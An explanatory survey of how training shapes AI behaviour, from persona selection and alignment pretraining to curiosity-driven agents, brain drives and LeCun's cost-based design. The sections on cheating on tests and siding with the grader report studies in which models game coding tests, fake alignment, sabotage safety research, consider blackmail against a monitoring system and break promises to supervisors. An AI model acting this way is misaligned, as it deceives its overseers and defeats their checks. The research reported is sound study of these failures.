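In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (Anthropic, 2026) explain such results with the idea, introduced earlier, that fine-tuning selects and refines one of the characters learned in pretraining, the Assistant. They suggest predicting what an example will teach by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, because training on the example makes the Assistant more like that character.

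This resembles updating a belief on evidence, like the earlier estimate of which coin someone was tossing. If *x* is the prompt and *y* the answer, then

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid x,y)}{P(\text{helpful} \mid x,y)} = \frac{P(y \mid x,\text{malicious})}{P(y \mid x,\text{helpful})} \times \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})}$$

Suppose the model initially gives a 2% probability that the Assistant is malicious and 98% that it is helpful. A malicious programmer puts a security flaw in half of all answers, and a helpful one does so by accident in 1%. After one flawed answer, the probability of malice is about 51%, and after two it is 98%. But if the user asked for flawed code, a helpful programmer would supply it as readily as a malicious one, so the probability stays at 2%. Training changes weights in small steps and doesn't literally carry out this calculation, but the example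 shows why the educational control could produce such a different result from nearly the same code.

Developers can use this through a technique called inoculation prompting, which adds a sentence to the training prompts to make the unwanted behaviour acceptable. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play rather than for actual bullying.

Their account also applies to cases that don't involve malice. A model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, without any examples of it doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. Evidence from models' activations also supports the account. The direction that distinguishes the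 Assistant also exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

Some behaviour fits the account badly. Models have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, answered yes in its reasoning, then no, then yes again. Strings of apparent gibberish can make a model comply with harmful requests, although they would not persuade any obvious character. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to limited ability, much as an author's ignorance can make a character say something false. That may be right, but the account becomes hard to test if lifelike responses always count as evidence for it while strange ones are put down to limited ability. Marks and colleagues also point out that the features researchers can interpret may be disproportionately those left over from pretraining, which would make the evidence for the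 account look stronger than it is.

Other results suggest that the account needs additions. In the cue-dependent models of Dubiński and colleagues, an irrelevant detail in the prompt can change which character answers, so these models don't have one refined Assistant. In *Story Imprinting*, assistants took on traits from stories about human characters, although the stories contained no direct evidence about the Assistant. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and leave open whether the Assistant explains everything a model does. The model might have goals of its own and play the Assistant only when doing so serves those goals. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so broadly.

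### Stories about AI

If fine-tuning selects from characters that a model has already learned, the pretraining text about AI systems should affect how the model behaves as an AI system. *Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), tested this by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion weights, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in their training text about AI. For two of them, the researchers added synthetic news stories, research papers and science fiction about AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents added for one model and well in those added for the other. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

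The test consisted of 4,174 questions that put an AI assistant in a situation and offered a good and a bad course of action. The added documents covered the situations in some questions but not in others. These are the rates at which the base models chose the bad action:

| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations covered by added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
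| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same fine-tuning on millions of conversations and a large set of preferences. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary web text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included documents about well-behaved AI. The effect of those documents therefore survived fine-tuning. Documents about badly behaved AI did no lasting harm, and the model pretrained with them did better after fine-tuning than the one pretrained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for fine-tuning to remove.

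A model can choose well between two written options and still behave badly, however. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini on the same kind of document. They added the documents after pretraining, in a stage known as midtraining, and followed it with reinforcement learning on maths and code. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the models differed in the expected order, though by less. In more realistic chats and tasks, models that had read about good and bad AI behaved about equally well on most tests. On one benchmark, the model that had read about badly behaved AI did better. But OpenAI's test was weaker, because it used 340 million tokens of these documents, about a sixteenth as many as Tice and colleagues used.

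Midtraining can also determine how a model interprets ambiguous examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models, each on documents about a different specification of how an AI should behave, and then gave both the same fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, by Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), tested how robust this influence is, using an invented job in which a model assigns crews to trading ships. Some models were trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter, and others on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. All were then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of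 the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured the opposite motive. The charter models now followed the charter only 13% of the time. So few examples had a large effect because the other 8,028 fitted both motives equally well, and only the 164 gave any evidence about which was right. The models still recited the charter and claimed to prefer rules to profit, so asking them about their values would not have revealed the change.

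The documents also didn't reliably extend behaviour to rules that fine-tuning had left out. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on clear examples of five of the charter's seven rules. The largest model followed the other two rules 53% of the time if it had been trained on documents about them and 19% if it hadn't. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Learning a concept from text does help a model follow rules it wasn't shown examples of, but in these experiments it was a poor substitute for showing the behaviour.

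### Cheating on tests

In these experiments, researchers chose the bad behaviour and put it in the training data. With reinforcement learning, a model can discover bad behaviour on its own, such as reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. For example, if the reward depends on code passing a set of tests, the model may learn to end the program before the tests run, or to recognise the test inputs and print the expected outputs.

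In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also behaved badly elsewhere. They pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. *Shallow Beliefs*, by Jose and Stastny (2026), reproduces the main effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a public model. The researchers trained it on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so it could pass them only by cheating, and gave it hints about how to cheat. They then tested its behaviour in other situations, such as whether it would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the law. The model became more misaligned as it learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

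Inoculation prompting worked here too. When the training prompt stated that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour, the model cheated just as much but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat. In another group's replication, the technique had no measurable benefit, so its effect may depend on the model or the setting.

Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same lesson before the reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then endorsed this view, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. Yet once it had learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 on their misalignment scale, while models that had cheated without being trained on the documents scored 0.25 to 0.36.

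They attribute this to the model's existing association between cheating and bad character, which the documents didn't remove. When they instead used documents to create a new association between reward hacking and particular ethical views, models that learned to cheat adopted those views. A model's statements about a concept are therefore a poor guide to how the concept will affect later learning.

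The harm is sometimes narrower. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, none of its answers on their main test were misaligned. But it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and the toxic persona feature became more active.

### Siding with the grader

A model can earn high rewards without having any concept of a reward. But a large language model has been trained on text about graders, scores and AI training, so it could learn to work out what its grader rewards and produce that. Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. In training, it looks the same as doing what the developer intends, as long as the grader rewards the right things.

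To separate the two, they changed what a model believes about the grader:

1. Take two copies of the same model. Train one on synthetic documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Train the other on documents stating the reverse.
2. Leave out any description of how AI models behave, so that there is no behaviour to copy.
3. Give both copies a task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and can then finish only by using it.
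4. Compare how often the two copies break the promise.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing rather than honesty therefore multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by 68 in the late version and by about 2 in the early one.

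A second set of experiments used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their preferences among those other three changed much less, which counts against the idea that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

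Anthropic has found similar signs in Claude Fable 5, according to Højmark and colleagues. Unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. Pushing the activations away from the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, so the model was using its concept of the grader. These results suggest that training on a reward can leave a model with something like a goal of its own, without anyone building it in.

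*Physics of RL*, a blog post with a simplified mathematical model, suggests why this might happen. A trick that works on only one kind of task improves only when training includes that task, while working out what the grader will reward is useful on every task. If 1,000 practice attempts are spread evenly over 10 kinds of task, each trick gets 100 attempts. If they are spread over 1,000 kinds, each trick gets one, but the general strategy can still benefit from all 1,000. In the mathematical model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided that the training is varied enough. If real training works the same way, the variety that developers usually add to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks could also encourage reward-seeking.

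### Good behaviour spreads too

Developers rely on the same kind of generalisation to produce good behaviour, since they can't provide an example for every situation. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Its behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training hadn't covered, and the improvement persisted when users tried to undermine it.

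The concepts from pretraining therefore let a short specification affect behaviour well beyond its examples, but they can also produce effects nobody intended. If a model learned only the exact behaviour in its examples, training on insecure code would have affected only its code, but training on good conduct in one area would not have improved its conduct in another. Developers can partly control the outcome by changing what an example implies. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, a short statement in the training prompt achieved what 200 million tokens of documents could not. But to write such a statement, a developer has to know in advance which behaviour the model will learn and how the model will interpret it.

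## Agents and brains that do have built-in objectives

A language model's developers provide the examples and ratings that shape its behaviour. Some other learners compute their own reward and choose actions that raise it. Animals appear to do this too, since newborns dislike pain without being taught. These learners have both prediction and drives, so studying them can help show what each contributes.

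### Surprise as a reward

Curiosity is the drive most closely related to self-supervised learning, because both make use of prediction error. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, built game-playing agents around a network that predicts what the agent will see after its next action. The larger the network's error, the larger the agent's reward. If *s* is the current view, *a* the action and *s*′ the next view, training pushes the same number in opposite directions:

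$$\text{predictor: } \min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|f_\theta(s,a)-s'\|^2 \qquad\qquad \text{agent: } \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|f_\theta(s,a)-s'\|^2$$

Training adjusts the predictor's weights θ to reduce the error, and the agent's policy π, its rule for choosing actions, to find situations where the error is large. When this works, the agent goes somewhere unfamiliar, the predictor learns what happens there, the reward shrinks and the agent moves on.

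Randomness can break this cycle. Suppose a maze contains a television whose screen turns black (0) or white (1) at random at every step. A passive predictor trained on footage of the maze learns to predict 0.5, the average. Its squared error on the screen stays at 0.25, but it keeps learning from the rest of the footage.

An agent rewarded for prediction error gets 0.25 per step while it watches the television. Suppose a new room gives an error of 1 on the first visit, and the error halves with each visit after that. Only the first two visits give more reward than the television, so once the agent has seen every room twice, it can do no better than to keep watching. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. An agent rewarded for low prediction error has the opposite problem, because a dark, silent room would trap it.

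Pathak and colleagues wanted to avoid a similar trap, in which an agent watches leaves in a breeze forever. Their agent predicts a learned summary of its view instead of the pixels. They produced the summary by training a network to infer, from two successive views, which action the agent took between them. Fluttering leaves don't help the network infer the action, so the summary can leave them out. When they replaced 40% of the agent's view with random noise, the agent still reached its goal every time, while a version that predicted pixels did much worse.

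This remedy fails if the agent can cause the randomness. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent learned to reach the maze's goal far more slowly, although with enough training it sometimes did so reliably. The researchers point out that even a perfect predictor makes errors when outcomes are random, so a curious agent will be drawn to the most random part of its world.

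*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by much the same team, lists four causes of high prediction error: too little experience, randomness, a predictor that lacks the information or capacity it needs, and training that failed to find a good solution. Curiosity should respond only to the first. The researchers therefore changed what the agent predicts. A second network, with random weights that never change, turns each view into a list of numbers, and the predictor learns to reproduce that list. The correct answer now depends only on the view. A television with 30 channels stops producing reward once the predictor has learned the numbers for each channel, even if the order of the channels is unpredictable.

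According to *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), this method is still prominent, but its reward is hard to interpret and fades at a rate that depends on how the network happens to learn.

### Games without a score

Pathak and colleagues tested their agent in VizDoom, a 3D game in which it was rewarded only for finding a vest in a maze of nine rooms. Starting 270 steps away, agents using the same learning algorithm reached the vest 100% of the time with curiosity and never without it. From 350 steps away, two-thirds of the curious agents succeeded. Replacing the curiosity reward with random numbers didn't work at all, so the benefit didn't come merely from adding variety to the reward.

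In Super Mario Bros., the agent received no score and still got through more than 30% of the first level. It learned to kill or dodge enemies, probably because an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game, which soon becomes predictable. It stopped at a pit that takes 15 to 20 precise key presses to cross. Falling in ended the game, so the agent never discovered anything new on the other side.

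The large-scale study extended this to 54 environments, where the agents received neither a score nor a signal that a game had ended. In 75% of the Atari games, the curious agent scored more points than random play. When curious agents controlled both sides of the game Pong, their rallies grew so long that the game software broke down. In a larger training run, the agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. But in a few games the curious agents did worse than random play, and Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often works because designers build games in which seeking out new things leads to progress. Seeking out new things might not lead to progress in a warehouse or a hospital.

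The agents' success is also weak evidence that they learned concepts, because agents that summarised the view with an untrained network with random weights still beat random play in 70% of the Atari games. Learned summaries had a clearer advantage when the researchers moved an agent to a Mario level with a different colour scheme, where only the agent with learned summaries benefited from its earlier training.

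Curiosity can also serve as pretraining. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on one VizDoom map with no external reward, then fine-tuned it to find a vest on another map with different textures. It learned faster than an agent trained from scratch with both curiosity and external rewards. In Mario, curiosity training on the first level helped on the second. On the third, the agent did reasonably well without further training, but further curiosity training made it worse. It reached a point it couldn't pass, and everything before that point had become predictable, so it had almost no reward left to guide it.

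In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, the hardest test was Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Agents rewarded only for curiosity found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms. The best agent rewarded for both curiosity and the score often found 22. This method was the first to beat the average human player without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. These were important results in 2018, but most later successes have also been in games. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik report in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) that robotics has made only limited use of curiosity rewards.

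### Rewarding a language model for its own confidence

Since 2025, researchers have also trained language models on rewards that the models generate themselves. Most of these rewards favour certainty, unlike curiosity rewards, which favour surprise. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) notes this difference and finds that rewarding confidence improves language models' reasoning.

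In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) took the kind of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and rewarded "self-certainty" instead. Self-certainty measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from an even spread, averaged over the answer. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.25 each score 0 bits. A probability of 0.7 for one token and 0.1 for each of the others scores 0.6 bits, and 0.97 for one token and 0.01 for each of the others scores 3 bits.

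The researchers trained a base model with 3 billion weights on 7,500 maths problems, using a different reward each time:

| Reward | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
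| Confidence | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

The model rewarded for confidence did nearly as well on maths as the one rewarded for correct answers, and better on programming, which the training hadn't covered. A confidence score contains no information about mathematics, so the training must have given the model access to an ability it already had. This is especially clear in a smaller model, whose score on school maths rose from 0.2% to 71.1%, mainly because it learned to stop answering chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense.

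The gains don't last if training continues. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded a model for answers that agreed with its other answers. The model quickly rivalled those trained on correct answers, but the reward could then favour confidently wrong answers. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that models trained on internal rewards eventually did worse than before training. It also reports little benefit for models already fine-tuned to follow instructions.

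*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five internal rewards and found the same rise and fall in all of them. Adjusting the training settings delayed the collapse, but even with the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Their explanation is that internal rewards sharpen preferences the model already has. Suppose the reward goes to whichever answer is most common, and that answer has probability *p*. If training fully optimised this reward in each round, the new probability *p*′ would satisfy

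$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. Each round multiplies the odds of the favourite by the same factor, whether or not the favourite is right. Suppose the factor is 3, and a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the right one 35% of the time and various others 25% of the time. After three rounds, it gives the wrong answer 95% of the time and the right one only 3%. Real training moves more slowly, but in the same direction.

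To check this on real problems, He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 maths problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial tendency to get the problem right or wrong. Training on problems where the model favoured a wrong answer could still correct its answers to two other problems. The model's confidence matched correctness better on those two, and training increased the effect of confidence on its answers. Internal rewards can therefore help when confidence and correctness mostly agree, and He and colleagues found them safer on small sets of problems. They expect more lasting progress from rewards tied to something outside the model, such as the true next word of a text or a program that checks answers.

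The five rewards also failed in different ways. One multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, and the model learned to write very short answers. Two others rewarded low average uncertainty, and the model learned to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Repetitive text is like the dark, silent room, and the model can choose it because, unlike in pretraining, it writes the text itself.

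Scoring answers with a model that changes during training can make this kind of cheating harder. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, when a fixed copy of the original model scored the answers, the new model learned within about 100 steps to add an easy, already solved problem to each answer, which raised its average confidence. Scoring with the current version of the model prevented this. But He and colleagues found that this kind of reward also declines eventually, but more slowly.

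### A world model first, a reward second

Dreamer 4, an agent from Google DeepMind, gets its knowledge of the world from prediction and then learns from reward. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent could learn only from 2,541 hours of recorded human play:

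1. A network learned to predict the next frames of a recording from the earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The researchers fine-tuned this network to predict, for each of 20 tasks, what players did and when they succeeded.
3. The agent practised inside the network's predictions. It chose actions, the network generated what would happen next and estimated the reward, and reinforcement learning improved the choices. The part of the network that predicts the world stayed fixed.

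In 1,000 hour-long test games, Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% and made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine them, in 29%. An agent built from Gemma 3, a model pretrained on text and images, made the pickaxe in 11% and never found a diamond. Part of the difference came from practice in the imagined game, which improved both the success rate and the speed. Agents trained only to copy the players also did better with the features learned by predicting video than with Gemma 3's. But those features were learned from recordings of the same game, so their advantage may come more from relevant data than from predicting video.

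The network learned most of its information about the game from video. When the researchers removed the players' actions from all but 100 hours of the recordings, it still learned to predict the effects of actions almost as well, achieving 85% or 100% of the possible improvement depending on the measure. It also learned to do this in two parts of the game for which its training data contained only video.

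The researchers tried to keep the agent's goals from influencing its predictions. They didn't give the task to the part of the network that predicts the next frame, because it might have learned that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find them. The agent would then have practised in a world where diamonds were too easy to find. For the same reason, the researchers trained the predictor on an ordinary sample of the recordings rather than the successful ones.

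People chose Dreamer 4's tasks, and during the test a fixed list determined which one the agent attempted next, so its rewards aren't drives of its own in the way that curiosity is. In this respect it resembles V-JEPA 2 with its goal pictures, but Dreamer 4 also used its rewards to learn habits that it could follow without planning.

### Two subsystems in the brain

Brains have innate drives. In *Two subsystems* (2026), part of an online series about brain-like AI, Steven Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of its volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. He thinks it starts with essentially random connections and learns everything it knows during the animal's life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. It controls reflexes and sends rewards and other training signals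 to the learning subsystem. A squirrel and a human can therefore have similar learning algorithms but learn very different things, because squirrels find it rewarding to bury nuts and humans find it rewarding to gain social status.

This division explains why the brain processes the same sights twice. A dark shape growing larger overhead may be a hawk, and a mouse must run from it without first learning to. The genome can't connect the escape reflex to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own patterns and nobody can know in advance which neurons will represent a hawk. The steering subsystem therefore has its own crude visual system, which is wired the same way in every mouse.

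The same argument creates a problem for Byrnes's account. People feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of a colleague they admire, but no gene can contain the concept of a colleague. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, writing in the magazine Asterisk, explains Byrnes's solution, which relies on circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Laughter is one of his examples:

1. An innate circuit makes a baby laugh when there are mild signs of danger but the baby is otherwise safe, as when a parent tickles it.
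2. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and tries to predict when this circuit will become active.
3. Connections that help the prediction grow stronger, and the others fade.
4. As the child learns more abstract concepts, the assessor comes to respond to some of them too, such as a harmless social blunder or a joke. The innate circuit can then react to situations it has no means of recognising by itself.

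A Thought Assessor is much like a probe, except that the label comes from an innate reaction instead of a researcher, and its output affects what the animal does. If Byrnes is right, evolution can attach a drive to a concept without specifying the concept. This requires only a crude signal that tends to occur at the right moments and a learner that has already formed useful concepts.

There is some evidence for parts of this. Marblestone cites a 2023 study in which Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if these regions contained many special-purpose circuits, but it doesn't show that those circuits train the cortex. Other researchers have identified hypothalamic circuits in mice that control the urges to seek company after isolation and to mate. This is strong evidence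 that innate circuits drive social behaviour, but not that they do so through learned concepts.

Songbirds come closer to the mechanism Byrnes needs. A young bird memorises an adult's song and then practises it thousands of times. Dopamine neurons, which carry a reward signal, respond to whether a note came out closer to or further from the memorised song. The bird wasn't born knowing that song, so its reward depends on something it has learned. When it sings to a potential mate, its brain suppresses these error signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, so even a small brain can use many separate training signals.

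The Thought Assessors are a conjecture. Byrnes expects there to be hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in and around the striatum, but Marblestone acknowledges that neither the biology nor the algorithm is fully worked out. He thinks testing the idea properly would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the brain learns from scratch. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes says that the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly accepts that the cortex does, and that most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, probably reject this. Others compare evolution to pretraining, which would mean that an animal is born with useful knowledge in its cortex. If they are right, the brain is weaker evidence that a general learner can acquire its concepts from experience alone.

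### Observation, action and control

Dupoux and colleagues also object to learning from scratch, arguing that no animal starts with a randomly connected nervous system. Their proposal for machines that learn autonomously nevertheless has much in common with Byrnes's account. The proposed architecture has three parts: System A learns by observing, System B learns by acting, and System M controls when each one learns or acts and what information passes between them.

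System A gives System B compact descriptions of the world, predictions about the results of actions, and rewards such as curiosity. System B finds better data for System A. Unlike a passive predictor, it can look more closely at something confusing, or intervene to find out which of two correlated events causes the other.

System M is innate in their design. It monitors signals such as prediction error, pain, low energy, and the sight of a face or a sudden drop, and uses them to direct attention and select a mode of learning. A baby's preference for faces, for example, provides plenty of the data needed for learning about people. Infants also prefer to look at sequences of intermediate complexity, a preference that would steer a learner away from both the dark room and the noisy television.

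Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is only a blueprint. Each part also depends on the others, because good perception requires well-chosen actions, which in turn require perception. To address this, they suggest imitating evolution, with one process that adjusts the whole system's starting state over many simulated lifetimes and another that learns within each lifetime.

### Where drives make a difference

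The best evidence about where an agent's concepts come from is an experiment on Dreamer 4's predecessor, which learned by playing. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the researchers stopped either the reward or the prediction of observations from shaping the agent's internal representations. The agent's performance depended mostly on learning from its observations. It used rewards to learn which actions to choose, but they contributed less to its understanding of the game.

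Drives can still have a large indirect effect on an agent's concepts, because they determine what it experiences. An agent that never leaves the first room of Montezuma's Revenge can't learn about the other 23, however good its predictor is. Byrnes thinks that an AI learning from scratch would need a curiosity drive early on, and perhaps also a drive to pay attention to people, since curiosity alone might lead it to study the shapes of clouds forever. Later it could do without the innate curiosity drive, because it would have learned that seeking information helps it achieve other goals.

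Behaviour depends on drives more directly. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model of its game and plans with it. If its reward were always zero, it would choose moves at random forever. A base language model trained without reward still writes coherent text, because it imitates the human behaviour in its training data. Byrnes regards this kind of imitation as very different from anything in biology, and therefore doubts that methods for steering language models will work on agents like brains. Writing safe drives for such agents is an open problem.

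None of these cases is a controlled comparison with a language model. Dreamer 4 and a language model differ in their data, network and tasks as well as in their use of reward. Brains differ from language models in almost every way, and nobody can raise an otherwise normal animal without drives. Drives also influence language models indirectly, because the people who wrote their training text were curious, hungry and eager to impress each other, and those drives determined what they investigated and thought worth writing down.

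A fairer test would be to record everything a curious agent sees and does, then train an identical network on the recording without letting it choose actions. If the second network formed the same concepts, the drive would matter only as a source of data. If it didn't, acting on the drive would have contributed something that prediction from the same data could not. Neither the curiosity experiments nor the Dreamer 4 experiments included this comparison.

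## Does the two-stage pattern support built-in objectives?

Nobody has trained matched agents with and without drives, so the case for built-in objectives rests partly on argument. In a detailed 2022 design, LeCun proposes that behaviour should come from objectives inside the machine instead of programmed rules, supervision or external rewards. People can use the success of language models to argue for or against this approach.

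### A fixed cost and a learned critic

LeCun's agent has a cost module that gives each state of the world *s* a single number, which measures the agent's "discomfort":

$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s) = \sum_i u_i\,IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\,TC_j(s)$$

*IC* is the intrinsic cost, and each *IC*ᵢ is a drive. For a robot, LeCun suggests drives to avoid dangerous heat, excessive force and a low battery. Other drives would lower the cost when the robot stands up, meets something new, receives praise or sees that people nearby are happy. Designers write these drives, and learning never changes them. This is meant to stop the agent from drifting into bad behaviour.

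*TC* is the critic, which does learn. The agent stores past states with their intrinsic costs, and the critic learns to predict later costs from earlier states. A robot that plans ten seconds ahead can't foresee that its battery will be flat in an hour, but its critic can learn to give a bad score to situations that usually lead to a flat battery.

To choose an action, the agent uses its world model to predict the results of possible actions, much as V-JEPA 2's robot arm did. It looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost *C* over all the predicted states, whereas the robot arm measured the distance from a goal picture.

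Planning is slow, so a faster network can learn to reproduce the plans, much as a practised driver no longer thinks about changing gear.

Another module, the configurator, adjusts the weights *u* and *v* to suit the task. Suppose a short route takes the robot over a hot plate, with a heat penalty of 6 and a battery penalty of 1, while a detour has a heat penalty of 0 and a battery penalty of 3. With both weights at 1, the totals are 7 and 3, and the robot takes the detour. If the battery is low and the configurator raises the battery weight to 4, the totals become 10 and 12, and the robot crosses the plate. The configurator can therefore change how much a fixed drive affects behaviour. If it could learn to set the heat weight to zero, an unchangeable heat term would not protect the robot.

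LeCun argues that specifying behaviour through objectives is simpler and more robust than programming it by hand. The designer only has to define what counts as a good outcome, and an agent with an objective can find another way to reach it when conditions change, while a preset behaviour may fail. But few developers of AI assistants now choose between objectives and hand-programmed behaviour. Their alternative to objectives is demonstrations and ratings, which can also be few in number and generalise to new situations, as LIMA's thousand examples did. LeCun's reasons don't show that objectives are better than demonstrations and ratings.

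### What his case against language models supports

LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build world models. *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, covers a talk he gave in Seoul in October 2026. He argued that language has proved easy for machines and the real world hard. No car can yet drive itself everywhere, although a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice. In his view, language models do well at code and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, whereas most information about the real world is much less predictable.

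According to the Vietnamese news report *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, he also compares how much data a language model and a child receive. A language model might learn from 20 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at 2 megabytes a second, has taken in roughly 115 terabytes through the eyes. However, much of this visual data is repetitive, so its size is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from it.

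Even if LeCun is right, these arguments are about what a system should predict, not what should drive its behaviour. V-JEPA 2, the kind of world model he favours, controlled a robot arm using a picture of the goal and no built-in drives. A developer could use his kind of world model and still specify behaviour with demonstrations, or use a language model and give it an intrinsic cost.

### From a loss to a cost

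The argument that language models support built-in objectives goes like this:

1. Next-token prediction is an objective that names no behaviour.
2. Training on it produced most of the competence of language models.
3. Designing an objective is therefore a better way to get competent behaviour than designing the behaviour.
4. An intrinsic cost is also an objective that names no behaviour.
5. Developers should therefore steer agents with intrinsic costs.

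People can dispute the second premise, since later training has added a great deal to what users get. A bigger problem is that "objective" changes meaning, from a loss in the first premise to a cost that drives action in the fourth.

The change matters because a loss and a cost can succeed or fail in different ways. A prediction loss works if it leads to accurate forecasts, which can be checked against the data, while a cost works if the actions that lower it are the ones people want, which no dataset can establish in advance. Suppose a designer gives a warehouse robot a cost of 1 for every parcel on the floor. The robot could keep its cost low by putting the parcels on shelves, throwing them out of a window or leaving them in the lorry. Next-token pretraining doesn't have this problem, because only better forecasts lower the loss.

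LeCun proposed in 2022 that self-supervised learning should provide the predictions his planner needs about the results of its actions. The success of prediction is good evidence for that part of his design, but hardly any evidence about the cost module, because pretraining doesn't test one. The curiosity experiments do test a built-in reward, but mostly in games where exploring tends to bring progress.

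### Useful conduct without drives

The argument against built-in objectives is that developers made assistants useful with demonstrations, ratings and written principles, without giving the models anything like hunger or pain. If these methods are enough to produce a capable and mostly well-behaved assistant, then innate drives are unnecessary, and designing them only adds a difficult problem.

This argument shows that a text assistant can be useful without drives. It is less informative about a robot that keeps learning throughout its working life, because such a robot has far fewer demonstrations to train on and nobody can rate in advance everything it might learn to do.

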